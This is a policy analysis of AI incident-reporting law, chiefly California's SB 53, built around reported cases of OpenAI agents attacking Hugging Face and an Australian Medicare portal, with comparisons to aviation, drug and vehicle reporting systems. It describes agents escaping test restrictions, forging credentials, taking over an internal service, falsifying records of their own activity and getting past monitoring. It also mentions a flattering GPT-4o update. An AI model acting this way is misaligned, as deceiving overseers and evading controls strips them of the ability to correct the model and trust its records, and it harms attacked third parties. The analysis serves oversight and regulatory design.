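The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena examined this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), within days of OpenAI's announcement. They thought it uncertain whether the attack met each condition and doubted that it met them all.

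**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August reports gave much stronger evidence of deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own activity. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI's report describes agents using forged credentials to take control of the company's internal service, and forgery almost certainly counts as a deceptive technique.

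**Subverting controls or monitoring.** OpenAI could argue that the false records were meant to fool the scoring software, which only marks a test and doesn't control or monitor anything. That is reasonable, but staff would presumably rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done. The forged credentials are harder to explain away because they got agents past the company's access controls. It shouldn't matter that the agents' ultimate aim was to pass the test, since they still bypassed those controls to do it.

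One condition is that the behavior occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack grew out of an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill on assigned targets. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI might reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites this kind of trickery. That argument would not apply to the events of early May, which happened during training.

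**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this condition would be the hardest to satisfy. The attack did limited financial damage, far less than a disaster on the scale that SB 53 describes. They also note that most improvements in AI models make such a disaster somewhat more likely, so the condition could exclude very little or a great deal, depending on how a court reads it.

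It is also reasonable to argue that the incidents were reportable. The deception only has to *demonstrate* increased risk, and the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both. OpenAI described the abilities they displayed as "a critical shift in the security landscape" in its own report, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that the risk has increased.

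Based on the evidence available since August, the first three conditions were probably met, and the last may or may not have been. A cautious company would have filed a report. But much of this evidence came from weeks of investigation that nobody had done when the 15-day period began. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach because they think reports should produce such information rather than require it.

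### The state's position

At a joint hearing of two State Assembly committees on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, did not give a number. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Earlier in the hearing, he had said that the state knew of the incidents from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation".

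A spokesperson for the office also told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. That is true, but few such incidents involve hundreds of a company's own agents attacking someone else.

Neither statement identifies the missing condition. In the exchange with Snow, Bauer-Kahan described the thresholds as computing power, spending, harm to 50 people and a billion dollars in damage. Neither of them mentioned deception, the only category that requires no harm. The hearing also took place 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records. OpenAI's witness was more careful than Snow and declined to classify the incident legally until the company had finished investigating.

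Snow's answer is the only official interpretation of the law on these facts so far, and other companies will probably notice it. But it is not a court ruling, and the office said it was still evaluating the thresholds.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents. Its witness testified that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organizations. Someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it, although they had been told they had no access. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, the witness said, so SB 53 would not have required a report about it whatever it had done. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

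### The Medicare breach

On June 18, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian government revealed the model had accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

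OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's account, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The model had reached four Australian government systems in all.

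OpenAI said it had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's handling of the incident.

Australia caused some of the later delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. Services Australia took another four days to notify the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. A strict reporting deadline does little good if the recipient treats the report as ordinary correspondence.

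### What a deadline would have changed

Reporting deadlines start when an incident is discovered. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on August 15, 58 of the 84 days had already passed. A 15-day deadline would then have expired on August 30 and brought the news forward by 11 days. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have brought it forward by 23 days if it had been in force.

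SB 53 probably would not have applied anyway. It has no exception for incidents abroad, but the Medicare breach injured nobody, and the published accounts do not describe the model deceiving OpenAI. Even if the law had required a report, OpenAI would have sent it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). SB 53 does not require developers to tell the victim of an incident, and it does not list foreign governments among the bodies with which Cal OES may share reports, so Australia might have waited just as long to learn of the breach.

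The 24-hour disclosure would not have helped in either case, because neither break-in put anyone in immediate physical danger.

There were more chances to report the Hugging Face attack early. In the table, each discovery counts as reportable as soon as the company made it, though this is not the likely reading of SB 53.

| What OpenAI discovered | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
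| Agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Agents in the hacking test had set off a security alert | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Agents had taken control of an internal service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

Neither deadline would have made a difference for the attack itself, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the day after, two weeks before a 15-day report would have been due. The useful reports would have been about the earlier events. With a 72-hour deadline, the state would have heard about all three before the break-in began on July 11, whereas with a 15-day deadline it would have heard only about the events of May by then.

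It is less clear that anybody would have used the warning. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, and nobody could have warned Hugging Face specifically, because OpenAI did not yet know that Hugging Face was in danger. Reporting would more plausibly have helped inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp in early July that agents were communicating with one another. If OpenAI had been required to describe the June alert to the state, someone with the authority to stop the tests might have learned about the message board.

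Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. This seems more likely than not, because SB 1047 counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident, even without deception or injury, and the agents defeated several such controls. OpenAI could still have argued that the failure did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, wording that could cause much the same trouble as the wording in SB 53.

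### OpenAI's proposal and its published cases

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while they are still being trained or evaluated, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

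SB 53's reporting duty already covers unreleased models, so the main changes would be the duty to monitor and the new kind of reportable incident. The duty to monitor could matter more than any deadline, given that OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach. The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare breach too, since the model reached non-public files. But the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service might not qualify on its own, because OpenAI was not a third party. An attack that wiped a hospital's files without exposing them would not qualify either if a court read the words about confidential information strictly.

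The proposal may also benefit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one expert's view that it could hinder competitors, who may find the new safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI has said that tighter security for its own tests caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lawmakers would have reason to check whether the definition was written to fit one company's past incidents, though a rule can be worth adopting even if the company proposing it stands to gain.

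OpenAI kept disclosing incidents, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No law is known to have required this, and the state learned far more from the disclosures than it would have from SB 53's four required fields. But when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to publish and when. Mission Local noted that Reuters, not OpenAI, had first connected the company to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

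### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

If that figure is right, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter as many cases by mid-October. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, however. The complaint's introduction does not define loss of control, and the term might cover cases too minor to publish, such as an agent ignoring an instruction for a few seconds. The allegation suggests that the number of cases depends heavily on the definition. SB 53 requires a report of lost control only if someone dies or is injured, and none of the known cases involved an injury.

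The rest of the complaint mixes facts that OpenAI has acknowledged with accusations that it has not. OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face and that it could have responded earlier to some signals. The Attorney General goes further, alleging that OpenAI:

- knew that its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight;
- misled the public about its safeguards;
- broke its own internal policies because it put growth ahead of safety;
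- obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

No court has ruled on any of this. The two sides also differ on how the attack was discovered. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that its own security tool raised an alert on July 19, and that it connected the alert with the attack a day later, after comparing findings with Hugging Face.

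The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and deceptive business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarized the accusations as making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. Neither claim requires the state to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. If Cal OES was right about the threshold, OpenAI did not break SB 53 by failing to report the attack, and the Attorney General needed another law.

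*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. Eighty violations would cost a defendant only $200,000 in penalties, although a court might count many more if it treated each misleading statement as a violation. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

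OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. It also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents too. The independent investigation is a weaker defense because it did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warning signs, a large part of what the Attorney General objects to. The part of the reply that Smalley quotes does not address the figure of 80.

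### Arnold and Llerena's remedies

Arnold and Llerena propose several changes to the reporting rules. Each has a drawback, and the events since July make some of these drawbacks easier to estimate.

They would first require companies to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, even if nobody has been hurt. They would also add events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but incidents without casualties could also qualify without it. The Hugging Face incident would clearly have qualified, and so would the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service on July 5.

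This would produce more reports. If the Attorney General's figure is right, OpenAI alone might have had more than 80 to file, and staff in the two positions Cal OES requested would struggle to follow them all up. Arnold and Llerena answer that a short report takes a company little effort, so the state can reasonably collect many, and that it could keep the narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They say little about the work of reading the reports. Some of their triggers would be easier to apply than others. A company can usually tell whether an agent entered a system without permission. Whether an event was "unexpected" depends on what the company expected, and it could always claim afterwards that it had expected the event.

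Their second remedy is to give governments more information about unreleased models, which are often more capable than any model on sale and which companies may run with fewer safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of internal use, but it sets no minimum standards for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a completed assessment creates a duty to report, a company has reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They would therefore set minimum requirements for assessments, and they suggest regular reports instead of hurried paperwork before each release.

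A company that had to report every embarrassing test result might run fewer difficult tests, although OpenAI's witness told the Assembly that the lesson of the attack was safer testing, "not less testing". Wijk and colleagues similarly acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, which would protect candor but make it harder for officials to ask about a particular incident.

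They would also allow a brief first notice, with details to follow, when a full report would interfere with containing the incident. This remedy best fits the Medicare breach. OpenAI waited until it had a detailed account, but a two-sentence notice in mid-August would have let Australian officials start checking their own systems, with little burden on the company. But early notices will sometimes be wrong, and the arrangement works only if the law requires a second report, which California, New York and Illinois do not.

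Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, may not need a rapid report to the government. That may be right, but a victim needs to know quickly. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, while Services Australia heard about the one on its portal from OpenAI. A separate duty to notify victims would inform them quickly without making every report to the government urgent. Arnold and Llerena do not propose one, and only list how quickly victims were notified among the facts that a report should contain.

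Finally, they want an agency with the power to write detailed rules and to investigate. The agency could require reports of new kinds of incident as they appeared and stop requiring them for familiar ones. Companies would lose some certainty, since the rules could change without a vote in the Legislature. Investigators could demand details that SB 53's form does not require, such as how hard it was to escape from the test, how long the company took to notice and whether it had seen similar behavior before. OpenAI has now voluntarily published many of these details.

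Investigations are expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, to study roughly one week of one incident. The proposed yearly budget for all of Cal OES's work on SB 53 was $618,000. Legal powers may not be enough either. The Attorney General can already issue subpoenas, but the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's answers contained very little new information.

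## How regulators learn from reported failures

A report of an AI failure helps prevent further failures only if somebody acts on it. Learning from a failure takes six steps. Somebody has to notice the failure and report it, and officials have to pick the report out from less important ones. Investigators then have to find the cause, the authority has to warn others who face the same danger, and a lawmaker, regulator or company has to change a rule or a design. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance of success, only about 26 percent of failures would lead to a change (0.8 to the sixth power).

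### Where the process breaks down

AI failures are harder to detect than failures of most other dangerous technologies. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI agent can break into a website and leave traces only in logs that nobody reads. OpenAI took about two months to notice that its model had entered Australia's Medicare portal. People who know about a failure may also keep quiet, often because they were partly to blame.

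Officials fail to sort reports properly when they receive too many or the wrong kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that duplicate reports of an automated-vehicle crash had little value for its investigators and sometimes confused them.

Investigators need methods as well as evidence. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that AI researchers have not yet agreed on how to classify incidents, investigate them or test whether a fix works.

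A crash in 1974 showed why American airlines needed a way to warn each other. On December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

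Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The institute found few details of how the agreement works, and no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies.

The last step fails if the people who understand the problem cannot make anyone fix it. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observed that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions. They also noted that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, possibly because richer countries can afford to act on what investigators recommend. Under California's SB 53, Cal OES can read a report about a dangerous fault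 but cannot order a repair.

### Learning from many reports and from few

Drug regulators receive so many reports that they can find patterns without knowing what happened to any particular patient. One common method, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. Suppose a regulator has 10,200 reports:

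| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

The ratio is:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

The reaction makes up 10 percent of the reports about this drug but only 1 percent of the reports about other drugs. The regulator can't tell from these figures whether patients who take the drug are ten times as likely to have the reaction, because it doesn't know how many people took each drug. The ratio could also be high because the drug causes few other problems.

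The PRR can be useful even when many reports are missing. If doctors had reported only half as many cases of every kind, all four numbers would halve and the ratio would still be 10. It is more sensitive to uneven reporting. If a news story doubled the reports linking this drug to this reaction, from 20 to 40, the ratio would rise to about 18 even though the drug was no more dangerous than before.

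Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested a rule that flags a drug and reaction if there are at least three reports and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 6.3 to 15.8, so the regulator would investigate.

The agency applied this rule to past reports to see whether it would have caught problems sooner. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official product information for 191 products. According to EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the rule would have flagged 217 of them (54 percent) earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of nearly two and a half years. It flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the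 study period. The extra work was manageable, at about seven assessments for each problem caught early. The agency concluded that statistics should supplement its other methods rather than replace them. The study can't show that officials would have acted on every early warning, but without those warnings, patients could keep taking a drug for years before its danger was recognized.

The same method could work for common, minor AI failures. If deleted files made up 5 percent of the reports about one company's programming agent and 1 percent of those about its competitors' agents, the ratio would be 5, which would be reason to investigate. But companies would have to file thousands of reports using the same categories, and no AI law yet produces that kind of data.

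Catastrophic incidents are far too rare for regulators to learn much by comparing the share of each developer's reports that describe a particular failure. Suppose Cal OES received six reports in a year, two about one developer and four about its competitors, and one report in each group described a model switching off its monitoring. The ratio of the two shares would be (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 18, so officials could conclude almost nothing about whether the first developer has a problem.

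With so few cases, officials have to investigate each one closely, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does after transport accidents. Investigators can learn a lot from a single event if they find a cause that also exists elsewhere. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway came off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Eight people had minor injuries and nobody died, but the board investigated in depth because the accident had endangered everyone on board. After a container ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore that March, killing six workers, the board's investigation led to recommendations for protecting bridges across the country.

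The NTSB has no power to regulate anyone. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, as does the chance to take part in an investigation and see what it finds. An AI investigation board could work the same way, but it would face two problems that the NTSB mostly avoids. First, if an investigation took as long as the bridge investigation, about twenty months, the developer might replace its model several times before it ended. Second, the evidence would be less reliable than evidence from aircraft, because AI agents can falsify records of their own activity, as investigators found some had done in the Hugging Face attack.

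### Pilots' confidential reports

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about close calls before similar events caused accidents. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA paid NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run a reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary, and before NASA shares a report, it removes anything that could identify the people involved.

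The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what a pilot gets in return. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, as long as the pilot meets four conditions:

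- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of becoming aware of the violation, or of when they "should have been aware" of it.

Under the last condition, a pilot can't extend the deadline by failing to check what happened, as a company may be able to do under SB 53.

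The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 alone it received 8,846, 69 percent of them from pilots, and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Specialists in each branch of aviation read the reports, which allows them to find the few urgent hazards among many minor mistakes. The reports also contributed to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars flight crews from nonessential tasks during critical phases of flight.

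NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Its evidence comes from an anniversary newsletter, which emphasizes the successes. Still, the list of rules and alerts is good evidence that reports of harmless mistakes can reach people who can act on them.

Harmless mistakes are much more common than disasters. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, regulators will miss most of the available evidence, because SB 53 mostly requires reports of actual harm.

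ASRS may be difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

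Anonymity would also be harder to protect. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report about a missed altitude, thousands of pilots could have written it. There are so few frontier developers that removing a name would hide less, which is also a problem for Cal OES's yearly summary. A confidential system might work better for individual engineers, who could report a close call without speaking for their employers. Engineers can already file confidentially through California's portal, but they get no equivalent of the FAA's promise.

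### Unreported drug reactions

Researchers can estimate how many drug reactions go unreported by searching intensively for reactions in a group of patients, for example through hospital records, and checking how many reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 percent, so under-reporting was widespread.

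Even serious drug reactions usually go unreported. In five studies of general practice, doctors failed to report 95 percent of all reactions and 80 percent of serious ones. In five hospital studies, 95 percent of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. The national monitoring program received reports of only 4 percent of the 674 cases that occurred over six years. An Australian hospital reported about 72 percent of severe skin reactions, which suggests that reporting depends heavily on local practice.

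These figures cannot predict how often AI developers will break SB 53. They mostly concern busy doctors in systems that relied on voluntary reports, whereas a frontier developer has a legal duty to report, lawyers to remind it and few reportable events to track. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit about 90 percent of the reports in the US FDA's central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite.

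The comparison is more worrying for incidents in customers' products. A hospital whose software gives bad advice is in much the same position as a doctor who suspects a drug. The hospital has other work to do, may not be sure what caused the injury and has no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone. Even a legal duty doesn't guarantee honest reports. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported.

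Incident reporting rates can be high. The FAA receives reports of about 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, according to one estimate in the longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed. For AI, this suggests collecting reports from customers and cloud providers as well as developers. The comparison is limited, because a bird strike is easy to recognize and rarely embarrasses the airline.

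### Automated vehicles and the Cruise crash

Automated vehicles are a closer comparison because companies must report failures of software that acts on its own. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

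Cruise met the one-day and ten-day deadlines, but neither report mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company first described it in a report on November 3, 32 days after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the earlier reports. Cruise had not completely hidden the facts it left out of the required written reports, because before filing the first one it had given the agency a video that included the aftermath of the crash.

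Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to submit a plan for better reporting. It also found four other reports that needed more detail and amended them. Fortune (2024) reported that California revoked Cruise's permit to operate without drivers and that the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

The Cruise case shows that a company can report on time and still leave out the most important fact. California's form for AI incidents requires much less detail, which makes such an omission even easier. NHTSA could also check Cruise's account against the video, while Cal OES might have only the developer's account.

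One crash led to a repair of the whole fleet. Similarly, an AI developer can often correct every copy of a model that it runs itself, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The consent order also required Cruise to report how many miles its cars had driven in each zip code. Ten crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but a hundred times less frequent over 10 million. SB 53 does not require its reporting form to include a comparable measure of how much people use a model. If one developer reported five incidents and another reported one, officials could not tell whether the first developer's models were more dangerous or just used more.

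Since June 2025, NHTSA has given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explained that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency itself often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted it directly after a notable crash anyway. Together with other changes, the longer deadline cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

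A deadline much shorter than the authority's own response time therefore achieves little. If nobody will read an AI company's report for two weeks, the authority could either allow more than 72 hours to file it or hire people who can read it sooner. An AI agent that is still running could do more damage during those two weeks than a car that has already crashed.

Crashes are much easier to define than AI incidents. A company can tell whether an airbag opened or an ambulance took somebody to a hospital, and it can estimate whether damage exceeded $1,000. Even so, companies sometimes confused the two basic types of automation on NHTSA's form. AI developers will probably find SB 53's test for deception harder to apply than those categories.

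### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim identify seven choices lawmakers make when designing a reporting system. The table compares ASRS, the crash-reporting order and SB 53 on each one.

| Design choice | ASRS | NHTSA's crash order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability for defects | Some of both |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Manufacturers and operators, to their regulator | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
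| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has progressed | Hazards and near misses | Crashes | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA only, and briefly | The regulator and the public | The state |
| What happens afterward | Alerts, research and a public database | Investigations and recalls | Review, possible sharing within government and a yearly summary |

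Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or for holding companies accountable affects most other choices about its design. A system for learning should make people comfortable admitting mistakes, but a company that expects a fine has less reason to be frank. Wei and Heim say this is why few systems try to do both, and they suggest that lawmakers who want both may need two separate systems.

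Under SB 53, companies report to Cal OES, which, like NASA, does not regulate the companies that report to it. This might make them more candid. But the Attorney General can sue a large developer for violating the law, and SB 53 contains no promise like the FAA's to keep the content of a report out of such a case.

Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and they note that other policies might achieve the same goals better. All nine industries they studied are American and had well-established reporting systems. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing among designs for a reporting system than for showing that reporting works.

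### Why companies miss or withhold incidents

If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, companies have an incentive not to look for incidents. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous agents. One reviews its agents' activity every day and finds and reports ten incidents, while the other reviews a small sample once a year and finds and reports one. Both have complied with the law, but the careless developer has less paperwork and appears ten times as safe.

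Written reports can also help people sue if a court orders the company to produce them. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly cite fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits, though their actual behavior may differ. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving investigators with less evidence even when they receive a report.

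Damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent to reporting. A developer that reports losing control of an agent could lose customers to a competitor that had the same problem and didn't report it.

Vague rules make it easier for companies to justify not reporting. When NHTSA's requirements for reporting vehicle defects were unclear, some manufacturers denied that there was a defect or that it was related to safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

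In late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. The companies may have had unpublished ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans specifically for AI safety incidents, and that it had already withdrawn a model update when GPT-4o became too flattering.

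### Four remedies

The most direct way to keep companies from deliberately staying ignorant of incidents is to require them to monitor their models. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice already commit to looking for serious incidents and keeping the records for at least five years. Lawmakers could also count the deadline from when a company should have known about an incident, as the FAA does for pilots.

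But monitoring can intrude on people's privacy. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of private conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. OpenAI's proposal to monitor models during training and evaluation would raise fewer privacy concerns, since most of the activity involves no customers. A monitor will still miss behavior that its designers did not anticipate. A "should have known" rule can also lead to disputes over what was obvious only in hindsight.

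Limited immunity would reduce the risk a company takes by reporting honestly. A state could promise not to penalize a company for a near miss it reported promptly, but exclude crimes, deliberate violations and incidents that hurt someone. The FAA's rules are a model for granting such immunity without protecting the worst conduct.

With immunity, a careless company might report every near miss and change nothing. The FAA limits this by withholding immunity from pilots with a violation in the past five years, but a company running millions of agents might never go that long without one. Immunity could also deprive victims of evidence. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by protecting only the report, so that courts could still examine the underlying logs.

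Whistleblower protection helps when a company knows about an incident and hides it. Under SB 53, an employee who reasonably believes that the company failed to report a critical safety incident can tell the authorities, and the company may not retaliate, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the company's response and inform the board every quarter.

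SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, who often do the safety testing. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. If an employee warns of a danger when no law has been broken, the danger must meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so a risk of 49 deaths might not be enough. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

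The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee can also sue, but lawyers disagree about what damages are available, which matters to anyone deciding whether to risk a career by reporting. The Institute for Law & AI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages, but according to an article in Tech Policy Press, the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages.

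Penalties have the best statistical support among the four remedies, though the evidence comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting. In states that closed the loophole for stolen encryption keys, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. These results reflect the whole reporting requirement, so they don't show how much of the effect came from penalties. Catastrophic AI incidents are also too rare to measure in the same way as identity theft.

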